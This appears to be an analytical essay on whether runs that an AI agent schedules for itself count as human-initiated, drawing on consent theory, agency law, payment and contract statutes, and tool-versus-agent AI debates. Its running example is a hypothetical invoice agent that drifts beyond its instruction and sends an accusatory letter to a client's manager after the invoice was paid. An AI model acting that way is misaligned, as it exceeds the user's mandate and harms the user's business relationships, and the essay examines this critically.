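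The user's intention to be paid also did not already include an intention to write to the manager. Brozzo discusses someone who intends to go to a concert and then decides to go by horse-drawn carriage. Choosing the carriage gives that person a second intention. In the invoice case, the user intended to be paid, and the agent supplied the means.

When a user leaves a choice open, how much that counts against human initiation depends partly on who makes the choice and what they know. An agent that could see the user's bank account and knew how much the user valued this client would fill in the plan more as the user would have. The later run would then carry out the user's plan better, but that would not mean the user had chosen the time and the task.

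### Permission and knowledge

Authorization is probably the first criterion people consider, because a dispute over the letter would quickly turn to what the user had allowed. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of agents that act on their own initiative, defines an agent's authority as the behaviors that its mandate and chain of delegation allow, "established independently of the agent's own policy". This restriction is useful because it prevents an agent from bringing the letter within its authority by concluding that the letter is necessary.

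But a person can permit something without starting it, like the host with the fireworks. And if an employee tells an agent to delete a shared folder without having the right to, the employee has still started that run. Whether the day-10 run was authorized depends on how much "follow up as needed" covers. The answer can settle whether the run should have happened, but not who started it.

Awareness is also a weak criterion, because a person can know about a run without having initiated it. A neighbor who knows that your alarm is set for 5 a.m., and could turn it off, didn't set it. The criterion also excludes runs that it should include. A user who schedules a monthly report may have forgotten about it by the fifth month, but the agent still didn't initiate that month's run.

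How much the user knows about the run also matters. Suppose the user opens the schedule on day 4 and sees an entry for day 10. If the stored prompt is "write to the client's manager about the unpaid invoice", the user knows roughly what will happen and can cancel it. If it is only "continue with the invoice", the user knows there will be a run, but not whether it will send another reminder or an accusation. Both cases meet the criterion as stated, but the user has a real opportunity to stop the letter only in the first.

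Still, awareness has a practical advantage over the other criteria. A developer can tell the user on day 3 what the agent has planned for day 10, even though it is too late to make the user's words on day 0 more specific.

### From run 1 to run 50

The invoice agent did damage in only three runs. Suppose instead that a user's message starts run 1, each run schedules the next, and the user sends no further messages. Does run 50 still have a human origin?

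On the ancestry criterion, a later run counts as human-initiated as fully as run 2 does, because none of the runs would have happened without the user's message. On the immediate-trigger criterion, the human origin ends at run 2. Neither answer is very satisfying, and a natural alternative is that the human origin fades along the chain. If a chain had 49 handovers, and each had a 98% chance (an invented figure) of preserving what the user wanted, the chance that all of them did would be 0.98^49, or about 37%.

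The choices an agent adds weaken a run's human origin, so this calculation is wrong to consider only the length of the chain. Suppose a user tells an agent to check every morning whether a payment has arrived. If each run stores the same prompt word for word and schedules the next run for the following morning, run 50 is as close to the user's request as run 2 was. The invoice agent, by contrast, had chosen a new recipient and a new kind of message by its third run.

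When the agent does add choices, each can be too small to look like a break from the previous run. Run 10 might shorten the interval between reminders, run 20 might copy in a second person, run 30 might drop the friendly opening, and run 40 might mention lawyers. Run 40 is then very different from what the user asked for, but comparing it with run 39 would probably reveal nothing wrong, so a check should compare it with the user's original message.

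Researchers have studied a similar problem in chains where one agent hands work to another. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* models delegation as a graph and requires authority to be "contained along every edge", so that no party passes on more than it holds. Applied to a self-scheduling agent, this would mean that run 50 could have as much authority as run 1, but no more. The rule is hard to apply to a vague instruction like "follow up as needed", because the agent can interpret it a little more broadly on each run without appearing to exceed it.

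*Overlaying Governance* (2026) has software check delegation chains continuously while agents run, and it includes delegations that are valid only under a stated condition, such as the region being the EU. A condition such as "while the invoice is unpaid" would have ended the invoice agent's authority on day 9, however many runs had come before, provided the harness could see the payment. But the framework has no general way to rank scopes by meaning and leaves that to each domain. Software can check whether an invoice is marked as paid much more easily than it can check whether a letter to the manager is a narrower or broader act than a reminder.

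*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes deliberate breaks in long delegation chains, warning that the distance between what the user intended and what an agent finally does can create an "accountability vacuum" because a user can't reasonably audit an agent many steps away. At preset points, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything downstream or halt and ask the human for renewed authority. An agent that passes work to its own later runs can't cover losses it causes the user unless someone with money backs it, so halting is the more realistic option here. If the agent had to halt after every tenth run, and the user's approval started the next one, human acts would start runs 1, 11, 21, 31 and 41 in a series of 50. The other 45 would still start without a human act, but none would be more than nine runs away from a human decision.

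### What the safety argument needs

Some people take comfort in the idea that an AI system acts only when someone asks it to. They reason that people can type only so many requests and normally see the result of one before making the next, so human attention limits how much the system does and how far a mistake can go before somebody notices.

Ancestry is too weak to support this argument. A person who types 20 requests in a day starts 20 runs, but an agent that wakes every one to three minutes, as in Persistent mode, would start 480 to 1,440 runs in a full day from a single request. Authorization is also too weak, since four words can permit any number of runs. Determination does limit the number of runs when the user sets a fixed schedule ("every Monday at 9" produces about 52 a year), but nobody has to pay attention to any of them.

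The safety argument that human attention limits the system requires a human act to be the immediate trigger of every run. A self-scheduled run doesn't meet that criterion, and neither does a run on the user's own Monday schedule. Although the criterion is too strict as an account of who started a run, the safety argument depends on it. It may be reasonable to call a scheduled run human-initiated in the ordinary sense, but that label isn't evidence that human attention limits the system.

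Even if a person starts every run, much of what the agent does remains unlimited, because one run can contain hundreds of tool calls. An agent told to "get this invoice paid" could send a reminder, a second reminder and an accusation in a single run that the user started by hand.

#### Tools that display and agents that execute

The best-known argument of this kind, from Holden Karnofsky's 2012 *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, is stricter. Karnofsky criticized an organization that worked on the risks of advanced AI for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool displays the result for a person to consider, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which shows a route and leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky was concerned with a future system vastly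 more intelligent than people, and thought it would be far safer if it only displayed its conclusions.

Karnofsky's line between tool and agent doesn't depend on who starts the run. An agent that sends a reminder as soon as a user asks for one is on the agent side, because it carries out the action itself. An agent that wakes itself on day 10 but only drafts a letter to the manager and shows it to the user is on the tool side for that step. The argument requires an immediate human trigger for each act that affects the outside world. In the day-10 case the agent sent the letter, so the letter fails this test, and it would have failed even if the user had started the run by hand.

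Karnofsky left room for relaxing the rule. If a tool needed to collect more data, people could gradually stop reviewing particular kinds of data collection once experience showed that they worked as intended. The "always allow" button in today's products relaxes review in a similar way but much faster, and it covers sending email as well as gathering information.

*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's response, points out that most software acts without human approval, as when a computer reallocates its memory or a car adjusts its fuel mix. This is a good objection to the idea that software is naturally a tool. But engineers worked out in advance how the car would respond, so its behavior scores well on determination even though no human act triggers each adjustment. An agent told to "follow up as needed" has no comparable rule to follow.

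Yudkowsky also admitted he had made little progress in stating precisely what we gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion. Part of the gain is fairly clear in the invoice case, because the user probably knew that the money had arrived and certainly knew what the client was worth.

#### Services that end

Drexler (2019) argues for a different source of safety in *Reframing Superintelligence*. Very capable AI, he says, could take the form of services that "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A system that performs a task with a limited time horizon need not have the open-ended goals that would give it reason to preserve itself or acquire resources. This argument depends on how the task ends, not on whether a person or a timer started it.

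A single self-scheduled run can satisfy Drexler's condition like any other run. A chain of them may not, because each run can be short while the series has no end. Claude Code's `/loop` expires after seven days, which bounds the series. Monitoring that a user requests in Persistent mode has no such bound, and *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* notes that its cost therefore has no natural limit. The user's Monday message doesn't set an end date either. None of the five criteria includes this condition, though determination would come close if it also required the user's words to fix when the series stops.

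#### Whether people will keep attending

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that tools will lose out to agents even if tools are safer, partly because agents are faster. If human review takes up half the time of a process, even an infinitely fast machine can't make the process more than twice as fast, so there is constant pressure to remove the human. The essay also argues that people check a system less as they come to trust it, until they carry out its suggestions without much thought.

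The point about trust is more damaging to the argument from human attention. A user who starts every run with a reflexive click satisfies the immediate-trigger criterion, but the click no longer shows that anyone has looked at what the agent is about to do. The argument therefore requires the user to trigger the run and to know what the agent plans to do in it, not just that it is about to start.

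The point about speed is strong only for some self-scheduled work. Drexler expects competition to push people to hand over tactical decisions, where reaction time matters, much more than strategic ones, where people have time to evaluate advice. An agent that checks a software test every two minutes would be nearly useless if a person had to start each check. The letter to the manager had already been in the schedule for seven days, so waiting another hour for the user to read it would have made almost no difference.

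## How far does a general consent such as "follow up as needed" reach?

A person can permit a run without starting it, so what "follow up as needed" permitted is a separate question. The *scope* of a consent is the set of later acts it covers, and nobody can list those acts in advance. Manson (2018) points out in *The Scope of Consent* that someone who lends a car doesn't know at which junctions the borrower will turn left, and the borrower needn't call the owner at each one. A request for five red apples leaves open which apples to bring, but doesn't cover green ones. Consent is "open-but-bounded" in the same way. "Follow up as needed" can therefore be a real permission even though it is vague, but the vagueness makes its limits hard to find.

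### Intentions, words and evidence

Dougherty (2021), in a book also titled *The Scope of Consent*, considers three accounts of what sets the limits of consent. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* illustrates them with the example of an owner who lets a friend stay in a summer house. The friend wonders whether the permission includes bringing a dog.

According to the intention account, it does only if the owner intends to release the friend from the duty not to bring one. This account gives people the most control over what they permit. In *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, Alexander, Hurd and Westen defend the underlying view that consent is a mental attitude and takes effect even if nobody communicates it. The invoice user surely meant to allow a second reminder, but can't have meant to allow a letter to a manager the user never thought of.

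Taken strictly, though, this account excludes too much. Suppose the owner says "bring your dog" while picturing a golden retriever, and the friend arrives with a Labrador. The Labrador is still welcome. Manson imagines a patient who agrees to a blood test without knowing that the syringe is Scottish. The consent is still valid. Manson argues that piercing someone's skin requires permission but using a Scottish product doesn't, so the patient has to intend only the piercing. In the invoice case, the exact day of a reminder is like the syringe's origin, but an accusation requires permission, since we would blame a human assistant who made one in an employer's name without asking.

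On the communication account, the hearer must also correctly understand what the speaker means to permit. The agent took "follow up as needed" to allow the letter, but the user hadn't meant that, so the consent doesn't cover it. Bromwich (2023), in a review titled *The Scope of Consent*, defends the requirement that the hearer receive the message. If a note lending someone a car slips behind a shelf, that person has no good reason to think they may take the car. An agent would be in a similar position if its harness had deleted the day-0 message by day 10 and kept only the agent's own summary.

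Dougherty rejects both accounts in favor of one that relies on evidence. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, quotes the principle in full. An act is within the scope of a consent at a given time if and only if three conditions hold:

1. The speaker has given consent and hasn't revoked it.
2. The evidence available to the hearer sufficiently supports the interpretation that the speaker intends the consent to apply to this act.
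3. The evidence the hearer would have after making the inquiries they ought to make also sufficiently supports it.

How much evidence is enough depends partly on how much harm a misunderstanding could do. On day 3, the user's words and the ordinary practice of chasing invoices are enough for a polite reminder, but on day 10 they are not enough for a letter that could lose the user a client. The letter also fails the third condition, because asking the user would probably have revealed the payment. Even a polite reminder would fail that condition on day 10, so the same message can be within the consent on day 3 and outside it a week later, although the user has said nothing in between.

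Ichikawa finds it strange that the scope of consent can change without the speaker doing anything. In one example, a friend asks to use someone's yard, and a passing train drowns out the owner's "yes". Under Dougherty's principle, the friend doesn't have permission. Ichikawa thinks the friend does have permission, but wrongs the owner by not checking. The day-10 letter is wrong on both views, since the user never meant to allow it. The views differ when a user did mean to include managers but hadn't made that clear. Ichikawa's view is more useful to a developer here, because it distinguishes consent that was too narrow from the agent's failure to check.

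Bromwich and Woodard object that Dougherty's principle relies heavily on intuitions about what is reasonable, so it gives little guidance when people disagree. This is a weakness in intermediate cases, such as a message to the client's accounts department on day 6. It matters less for the two messages in the example because, under all three accounts, the consent covers the day-3 reminder but not the day-10 letter.

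The words "as needed" also set a condition. Chadha's *Conditional Consent* distinguishes conditions that limit what a consent covers from conditions that determine whether someone consents at all. "As needed" is most naturally read as a limit on coverage. The user permits only necessary follow-ups, and none was necessary after day 9. But "needed" could mean needed in fact or needed in the agent's judgment. On the first reading, an agent that couldn't have known about the payment would still have exceeded the consent. On the second, the consent would cover any sincere mistake, however foolish. The law on human agents falls between these readings and counts the agent's judgment if it is reasonable.

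### The authority of a human agent

American courts often turn to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law. In agency law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal, with the principal's assent and under the principal's control. The central rule, section 2.02, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), gives a human agent *actual authority* to do what the principal's words designate or imply, and whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". The test is how the agent reasonably understands those words and objectives "when the agent determines how to act".

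An agent has *express* authority to do what the principal directly asked for and *implied* authority to do what is incidental to that request. Someone hired to drive a package across the country has implied authority to buy gasoline. Someone hired to buy rare books may sign a purchase contract, but not one that sends the principal's unrelated injury claims to arbitration.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives an example closer to "follow up as needed". A manager tells an assistant to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by 9 a.m. and then picks up the phone. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. Given the urgency and the lack of other instructions, the assistant likely had authority to choose it. A principal who grants wide discretion may regret it but still has to accept the agent's reasonable choices. So the invoice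 user couldn't disown the day-3 reminder just because the client found it annoying.

Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies the same rules to a much vaguer request: a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The user doesn't say which customers to target or how to market the products. A human agent given this task would have to reasonably infer what the principal wanted done.

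By this standard, the second reminder is plainly incidental to getting paid. The letter to the manager is more like the arbitration clause, because it put at risk the user's relationship with the client, which the instruction had nothing to do with. Past practice could change that assessment. DeMott's *Ratification* quotes a comment to section 2.02 under which it matters whether the principal knew of similar earlier acts and acquiesced in them. If the user had watched the agent write to managers about other invoices and never objected, the letter would be easier to defend. A user who saw only the day-3 reminder and said nothing has acquiesced in reminders, but not in letters to managers.

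### Authority that has to last until day 10

A human assistant usually acts soon after deciding what to do, but in a self-scheduled run, the agent can act a week after deciding. If the stored prompt already called for the letter, a developer could argue that the agent's understanding only had to be reasonable on day 3, when it made that decision.

Section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) is against that reading. It says a human agent has actual authority if, "at the time of taking action", the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the act done. The agent sent the letter on day 10, so the belief had to be reasonable then. Storing a decision on day 3 therefore can't preserve the authority the agent had that day. In the later run, the agent has to reconsider whether the user would want the letter, using the information it has by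 then.

Under section 3.09, authority can also end before the agent acts, if circumstances arise from which the agent "should reasonably conclude" that the principal would no longer assent. Payment of the invoice would be such a circumstance, but only if the agent had reason to know about it. If the money went into an account the AI agent couldn't see, a human in its place might still have had authority to send a routine reminder on day 10. But human agents also have a duty of care, and sending an accusation without first asking whether the client had paid would probably breach it. The law thus distinguishes exceeding authority from using it carelessly, much as Ichikawa does for consent.

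Consent can also lapse over time without any event ending it. Manson describes someone who says yes to a kiss, but the other person runs off and returns after a week's holiday, or after 20 years. The speaker set no time limit, but the context implies one. Ten days is a normal period for chasing an invoice, so age alone wouldn't invalidate the user's consent. A follow-up two years later would be much harder to justify.

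The principal can revoke authority at any time, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice. A human assistant who is told "leave the client alone" remembers it, but an AI agent might receive the same message in one session while an older entry stays in the schedule. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns of a related problem in delegated work, where one agent may continue because it assumes a withdrawn consent is still in effect. A harness that lets the user revoke consent should therefore cancel the stored runs that depend on it.

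### Approval after the fact

A principal can also approve an unauthorized act afterwards, which lawyers call *ratification*. The law then treats the act as if it had been authorized all along. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains that ratification requires more specific consent than ordinary authority. A principal can authorize an agent's future dealings in general terms, but to ratify, the principal must approve a particular act and know all the material facts.

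In a Colorado case that DeMott describes, a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The client then recovered the same sum from a fund that protects clients of dishonest lawyers. The insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by taking the fund's money. The court held that this wasn't clear without further investigation of the facts. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification* similarly requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of the relevant events.

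If the invoice user gets a notification on day 10 that reads "follow-up complete" and dismisses it, the user hasn't ratified the letter, because the notification mentions neither the manager nor the accusation. But according to Harris, in *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, the law can attribute an act to a principal who knew the material facts and tried to take advantage of the act or waited too long to object. A user who read the letter on day 11 and let it stand for a month might therefore have adopted it.

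### What survives when the agent is software

All these rules concern agents who are legal persons, and a computer program isn't one. DeMott explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that a program can't be an agent or a principal in the common law because it can't hold rights or owe obligations. The law treats it as an instrument of the person who uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine, even if it malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated. A piece in *Communications of the ACM* argues that the law should instead treat sufficiently sophisticated programs as legal agents, to protect users and the people who deal with them.

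If the agent is only an instrument, it can't exceed its authority in the legal sense, and the user may have to answer to the client for the letter. But that doesn't show that the user agreed to send it. Someone whose fax machine sends a document to the wrong number hasn't consented to the disclosure, even if they have to deal with the consequences. We still need a way to tell which acts the user permitted, and the tests for human agents can help.

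Desai and Riedl take a similar view. They reject applying agency law directly to AI agents, because software can't agree to a relationship and doesn't fear a lawsuit. Instead, they use it to specify goals to meet and harms to avoid. Kolt (2026), the published version of the earlier paper, likewise doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on AI agents. The penalties that discipline human agents therefore suit AI agents poorly, but a developer can still build in the requirement that an agent interpret an instruction reasonably when it acts. In the invoice case, the harness could require the agent to check again for payment before it sends any message about money owed.

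### Broad consent in medical research

Medical researchers have argued for years about a form of consent even more open than the invoice user's. Biobanks store blood and tissue for studies nobody has designed yet. Under *broad consent*, donors agree once, when they give the sample, to future research of a general kind.

Manson thinks donors can clearly consent in this way. They permit any act within a defined category, in this case research, without knowing which studies will take place. They don't permit the biobank to sell their data or pass it to the police or an insurer. *Broadening consent—and diluting ethics?*, an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, lists the usual arguments for broad consent: its benefits are high, its risks are low, it respects autonomy, and it fits current practice. Supporters also require that the biobank handle information safely, that donors be able to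 withdraw, and that an ethics board approve expanded research.

The same article, *Broadening consent—and diluting ethics?*, rejects this case. It argues that the conditions are either too strict to allow any research or too weak to deal with the important problems, and that broad consent can hide serious ethical problems and threaten trust. In a reply to Manson, Ploug and a co-author (2020) raise the "expiry problem", which is that consent may no longer fit as research methods, purposes, types of data and governance change. They favor *meta consent*, in which people choose in advance how researchers should ask them about different kinds of study.

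This dispute is partly about what counts as consent. Medicine normally requires *informed* consent, so researchers must give donors specific information about specific acts, which they can't do for a study nobody has planned. Manson's argument shows that donors can give permission without that information, but not that their permission meets medicine's higher standard. An invoice user isn't a research subject, so the lower standard may be enough for routine reminders.

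The conditions attached to broad consent are harder to meet. "Follow up as needed" fixes a purpose, and the user can withdraw if they know about the schedule. But an ethics board would review a new kind of study, and nobody independent reviewed the agent's roughly comparable move from reminders to accusations. Some products have an automated check that could provide this review, but it is designed to block dangerous actions, not to protect the user's business relationships. The user also has something at stake that a donor usually doesn't, because the agent writes in the user's name.

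The expiry problem also applies to agents, and it arises much sooner. A biobank's methods may take years to change, but the invoice agent changed its method within ten days, and the client's payment removed the reason to follow up a day before the letter. How long a general consent remains valid therefore depends less on how much time has passed than on how quickly the facts and the agent's methods change.

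### Delegated timing and unimagined options

The best argument for treating the later runs as the user's own is that the user chose the vague wording on purpose. Someone who wanted a reminder on day 3 could have asked for one. By saying "as needed", the user left the timing to the agent to avoid having to think about it, and an agent that asked about every date would defeat that purpose. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) supports this view in its discussion of access to online platforms, describing an agent that stays within its authorized scope as exercising the user's autonomy.

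This argument succeeds for the timing of the reminders. The user left the day to the agent, so it would be unfair to complain that the agent picked day 3. But permission to decide when to write doesn't include permission to decide whom to write to or what to accuse them of. Even for timing, the argument shows that the user accepted the agent's choice of day, not that the user made it. If a human assistant had picked day 3 under the same instruction, the reminder would be authorized, and we would still say the assistant decided when to send it.

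On the other side, someone could argue that nobody can consent to an option neither party had thought of. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* offers some support, arguing that consent is valid only if the two parties share an understanding of how the boundaries between them will change. On day 0, neither the user nor the agent had considered writing to the manager, so they had no shared understanding of it.

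As a general rule, this would exclude too much. A patient can consent to the use of a Scottish syringe without either the patient or the nurse having thought about one, and a driver can take a detour that the car's owner never imagined. If consent covered only acts that someone had considered in advance, it would be useless for delegation. The objection is convincing if it is narrowed to say that a general consent doesn't extend to an unforeseen *kind* of act that would need its own permission. In Bromwich's example, someone who borrows a new car may run errands in it but not enter it in a demolition derby, even if the owner never thought of derbies. The letter to the manager is excluded for the same reason, but a reminder with different wording, on a day nobody had in mind, is not.

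The user's general consent was therefore valid, and it covered reminders for as long as the client owed the money. But it would equally have allowed a reminder on day 4, or a phone call, so the run began on day 3 because the agent chose that day. The user also can't initiate a run by ratifying it afterward. On day 11 the user can approve the letter, but the run ended the day before. A general consent gives permission within limits, and a run can have that permission without the user having initiated it.

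## How do existing laws separate consenting to an act from starting it?

Existing laws often treat consenting to an act and starting it as separate facts, and the consequences can differ for each. For example, someone who joins a gym agrees to a monthly charge, but the gym starts each one. Lawmakers faced such cases long before AI agents could schedule their own work, because software was already moving money, placing orders and dialing phone numbers automatically.

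### Payments in the EU

The EU's second Payment Services Directive classifies payments by who initiates them. The *payer* is the person whose account the money leaves, and the *payee* is the person who should receive it. When a gym collects a membership fee by direct debit, the member consents to the payment but the gym initiates it, because the directive describes a direct debit as "initiated by the payee on the basis of the consent given by the payer" (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2025).

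This affects when a bank has to check that the customer is really there. When the payer initiates an electronic payment, the bank must apply *strong customer authentication*, which requires at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a password, a phone in the customer's possession or a fingerprint. For a remote payment, the check must also be tied to a specific amount and payee, so a customer's approval of a €40 payment to a gym can't be used for a €400 payment to someone else.

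The bank makes no such check when the gym collects its monthly charge, but the member may be able to get the money back afterwards. A payer can claim a refund of a payment they authorized if the authorization didn't state the exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected, given their previous spending, the contract and the circumstances. The payer has eight weeks to ask, and the bank then has ten business days to pay or explain its refusal. For direct debits in euros, the payer doesn't need a reason.

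These refunds apply even though the payer consented. The test of reasonable expectation would also separate the invoice agent's second reminder from its accusation.

For some payments, a bank's contract can rule out a refund for an unexpectedly high charge if the payer gave consent directly to the bank and, where applicable, had information about the payment at least four weeks ahead.

The directive also covers payments that users schedule themselves. If a payer places an order today and agrees with the bank that the money will go out next Friday, the payer still initiates the order and can revoke it until the end of the business day before that Friday. This supports the earlier conclusion that a user who schedules a reminder for day 3 has started it.

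A payer can also use a *payment initiation service*, a company that places a payment order from the payer's account at another institution. The company initiates the payment with the payer's consent, but strong authentication still applies. If the payer disputes the payment as unauthorized, the company has to prove that its part of the process worked properly. An agent that pays bills closely resembles such a service, but whether its developer legally provides one would depend on how the agent accesses the account.

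#### The new regulation

The EU plans to replace the directive, partly with a Payment Services Regulation. The compromise text that the Council of the EU circulated in April 2026 keeps the division and explains it more fully in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that give a law's reasons. A payer would authenticate once when setting up a mandate with a merchant, and wouldn't need to authenticate again for the merchant's later charges. This exception would cover only charges that the merchant initiates "without any interaction or involvement of the payer". Merchant-initiated charges would get the same consumer protections as direct debits, except the right to a refund without giving a reason.

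The text also describes a series of transfers involving a payer, a payee and the payer's bank. The payer and payee agree on the frequency and amounts, which can vary. The payer authenticates when instructing the bank at the start and does nothing further. The payee then requests each transfer, and the bank initiates it.

According to TLT's *EU proposals for new payment services legislation*, the European Commission's original proposal defined initiation as the steps necessary to prepare a payment for execution, including placing the order. Under that definition, a general agreement made months earlier wouldn't by itself make someone the initiator.

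The regulation is not yet law. The Council adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on October 29, 2026. Berryman (2026) reported the vote a few days later in *Two EU sites, two clocks*. Parliament's second reading, signature and publication were still to come. PwC Legal expects most of the regulation to apply 21 months after it enters into force, and some provisions after 27 months. If it entered into force in January 2027, most of it would apply from October 2028.

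Neither set of rules clearly covers an agent that works for the payer and chooses when to pay. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to pay every supplier invoice that matches an approved purchase order. The law firm says this turns a one-off instruction into an ongoing mandate. EU law's detailed rules for ongoing mandates mostly cover payments that the payee requests. If the agent's payment counts as initiated by the payer, the bank has to authenticate a person who may not be available at the time, unless an exemption applies.

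### Payments in the US

Under Regulation E, the US rules on consumers' electronic payments mentioned earlier, a transfer is unauthorized if someone else initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit. Bankers Compliance's *Electronic Fund Transfers* quotes the full definition, which has three exceptions. Two concern fraud by the consumer and transfers started by the bank itself. The third matters most for agents because it covers anyone to whom the consumer "furnished the access device", meaning a card, code or other means of getting into the account.

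Suppose a consumer lends a co-worker a debit card to buy lunch, and the co-worker buys a television. The co-worker initiated that purchase without permission, but the consumer is still fully liable unless they had already told the bank that the co-worker's transfers were no longer authorized. The rule depends on who handed over the card and what the bank has since been told, because the bank can't know what the two of them agreed.

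A consumer furnishes an access device only by handing it over willingly. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explains in its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* that someone tricked by a fraudster into sharing account details hasn't furnished one. But a user who types a banking password into an agent's settings does so willingly, and that doesn't become fraud if the agent later does something unexpected.

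Who initiates a transfer is less clear when an AI agent makes it. Lexaris's copy of the current regulation defines a person as a natural person or an organization, and software is neither. The initiator would therefore have to be the consumer, using the agent as a tool, or the company that runs the agent. If it is the consumer, the transfer isn't unauthorized, because the definition of an unauthorized transfer requires someone else to have initiated it. If it is the company, the consumer probably furnished the access device by giving the company the password. In both cases the consumer is likely to bear the loss as far as the bank is concerned.

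Regulation E has separate rules for transfers that a consumer has "authorized in advance to recur at substantially regular intervals" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). The consumer must sign or similarly authenticate a written authorization, and can stop a payment by notifying the bank at least three business days ahead. If the amount will differ from the previous transfer or from the amount agreed, the payee or the bank must send written notice of the amount and date at least ten days before the transfer. The consumer can choose to receive notice only when the amount falls outside an agreed range.

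This is a sensible way to handle a general consent, because the consumer agrees once and then gets a warning only when something changes. But an agent told to pay bills "as needed" may pay on days 3, 10, 12 and 31. Those payments would probably fall outside the rule because they don't occur at substantially regular intervals, so the consumer would lose the right to a warning even though the payments are harder to predict.

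### Contracts made by software

Contract law more readily treats a program as having started something. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. According to the law firm Proskauer, the District of Columbia and every US state except New York have adopted it. The act defines an *electronic agent* as a program or other automated means "used independently to initiate an action" or to respond to one, "without review or action by an individual". A self-scheduling agent fits this description well.

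The Act nevertheless attributes the result to a person. An electronic record, such as an email, is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comments treat the actions of a person's electronic agent as that person's own. In one example, a person's computer orders goods when it receives inventory information within set parameters, and the order is attributed to that person just as if they had typed it. Two programs can form a contract without any individual knowing about it, because the necessary intention comes from how people programmed and used them.

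The comments justify this by treating the program as a tool, as the common law does. But the drafters expected that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and said that courts could then interpret the definition to recognize the new abilities. They didn't say whether this should change who is bound. The invoice agent is closer to what the drafters had in mind than the inventory program is, because it chose the recipient and the accusation on its own, while the inventory program follows parameters that someone chose.

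The comments also say that the rule keeps a record from being ascribed to a machine instead of "the person operating or programing the machine". For a business that set up its own ordering system in 1999, the operator and the programmer could easily be the same person. The user operates an AI agent, but the developer programs it. The Act's introduction is clearer and says that a machine's actions bind its user, whether or not a human reviewed the transaction.

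Users get little protection if their own agent makes an error. The Act lets an individual avoid the effect of an error they made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. A user whose own agent made the error has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar definition. TinyFish's *The load bearing word* quotes its requirement that no individual reviews or acts "at the time of the action or response". Under this wording, the program is still the one acting on day 10, even if a person typed a message on day 0. The statute recognizes the resulting contract only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. As TinyFish points out, the statute doesn't say what makes an action attributable; Congress left that to the common law.

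The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), lets the parties to a contract agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't agreed, it attributes an action to the person who uses the system to carry it out. That person is the user rather than the developer, unless the developer is also the one using the system.

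Under UNCITRAL's text, the other party also can't rely on an automated action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Suppose the invoice agent offers the client a 95% discount for paying that day. The offer is still the user's, but a client who accepts it may not be able to hold the user to it, since few suppliers would knowingly make such an offer. The text is only a model and has no legal force until a country enacts it.

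### Telephone calls

The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls made with an "automatic telephone dialing system" unless the person called has consented. For years, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) treated the capacity to dial without human intervention as an autodialer's basic function. Courts therefore had to decide how much intervention was enough. In a 2020 case against Hilton's timeshare business, a federal appeals court held that a system whose software selected the numbers but dialed them only after employees clicked wasn't an autodialer.

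The Supreme Court took a different approach in *Facebook v. Duguid* in 2021, holding that an autodialer must use a random or sequential number generator, as the statute says. The Court observed that every device needs some human intervention and refused to make judges decide "how much automation is too much". The ruling is a warning for anyone who wants to define a human-initiated run by counting clicks, though the Court was interpreting one statute and didn't say that the distinction between human and automated action was meaningless.

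In a 2013 ruling about telemarketers working for the satellite company DISH Network, the FCC also said that a company initiates a call by taking the steps necessary to physically place it. Having some role in the causal chain is generally not enough. The FCC thus rejected something close to the ancestry criterion, under which a run counts as human-initiated if any earlier human act led to it. But it held that a seller could still be liable for calls its telemarketer initiated.

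### Page fetches and scheduled tasks

Website owners face a similar question when software visits their pages. Many publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated visitors should leave alone. Compliance is largely voluntary, so the companies that run the software decide when to follow the file.

Google separates its automatic crawlers from what it calls user-triggered fetchers, which generally ignore robots.txt because a user asked for the page. OpenAI similarly separates its GPTBot crawler, which collects material for training models, from ChatGPT-User, which opens pages in response to what users do in ChatGPT. OpenAI says robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a user initiated the action.

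Whether a scheduled task's fetch counts as a user's request depends on the company. Google comes closest to answering this with Feedfetcher, which retrieves news feeds. After a user turns on a service that needs a feed, Feedfetcher retrieves it repeatedly, typically no more than about once an hour. Google describes Feedfetcher as acting for the human user and has it ignore robots.txt. Under this approach, one past request is enough to make all the later fetches user-triggered. OpenAI's explanation clearly covers a question someone has just typed, but it doesn't settle whether a page that ChatGPT opens at 7 a.m. for a scheduled task also counts as the user's request.

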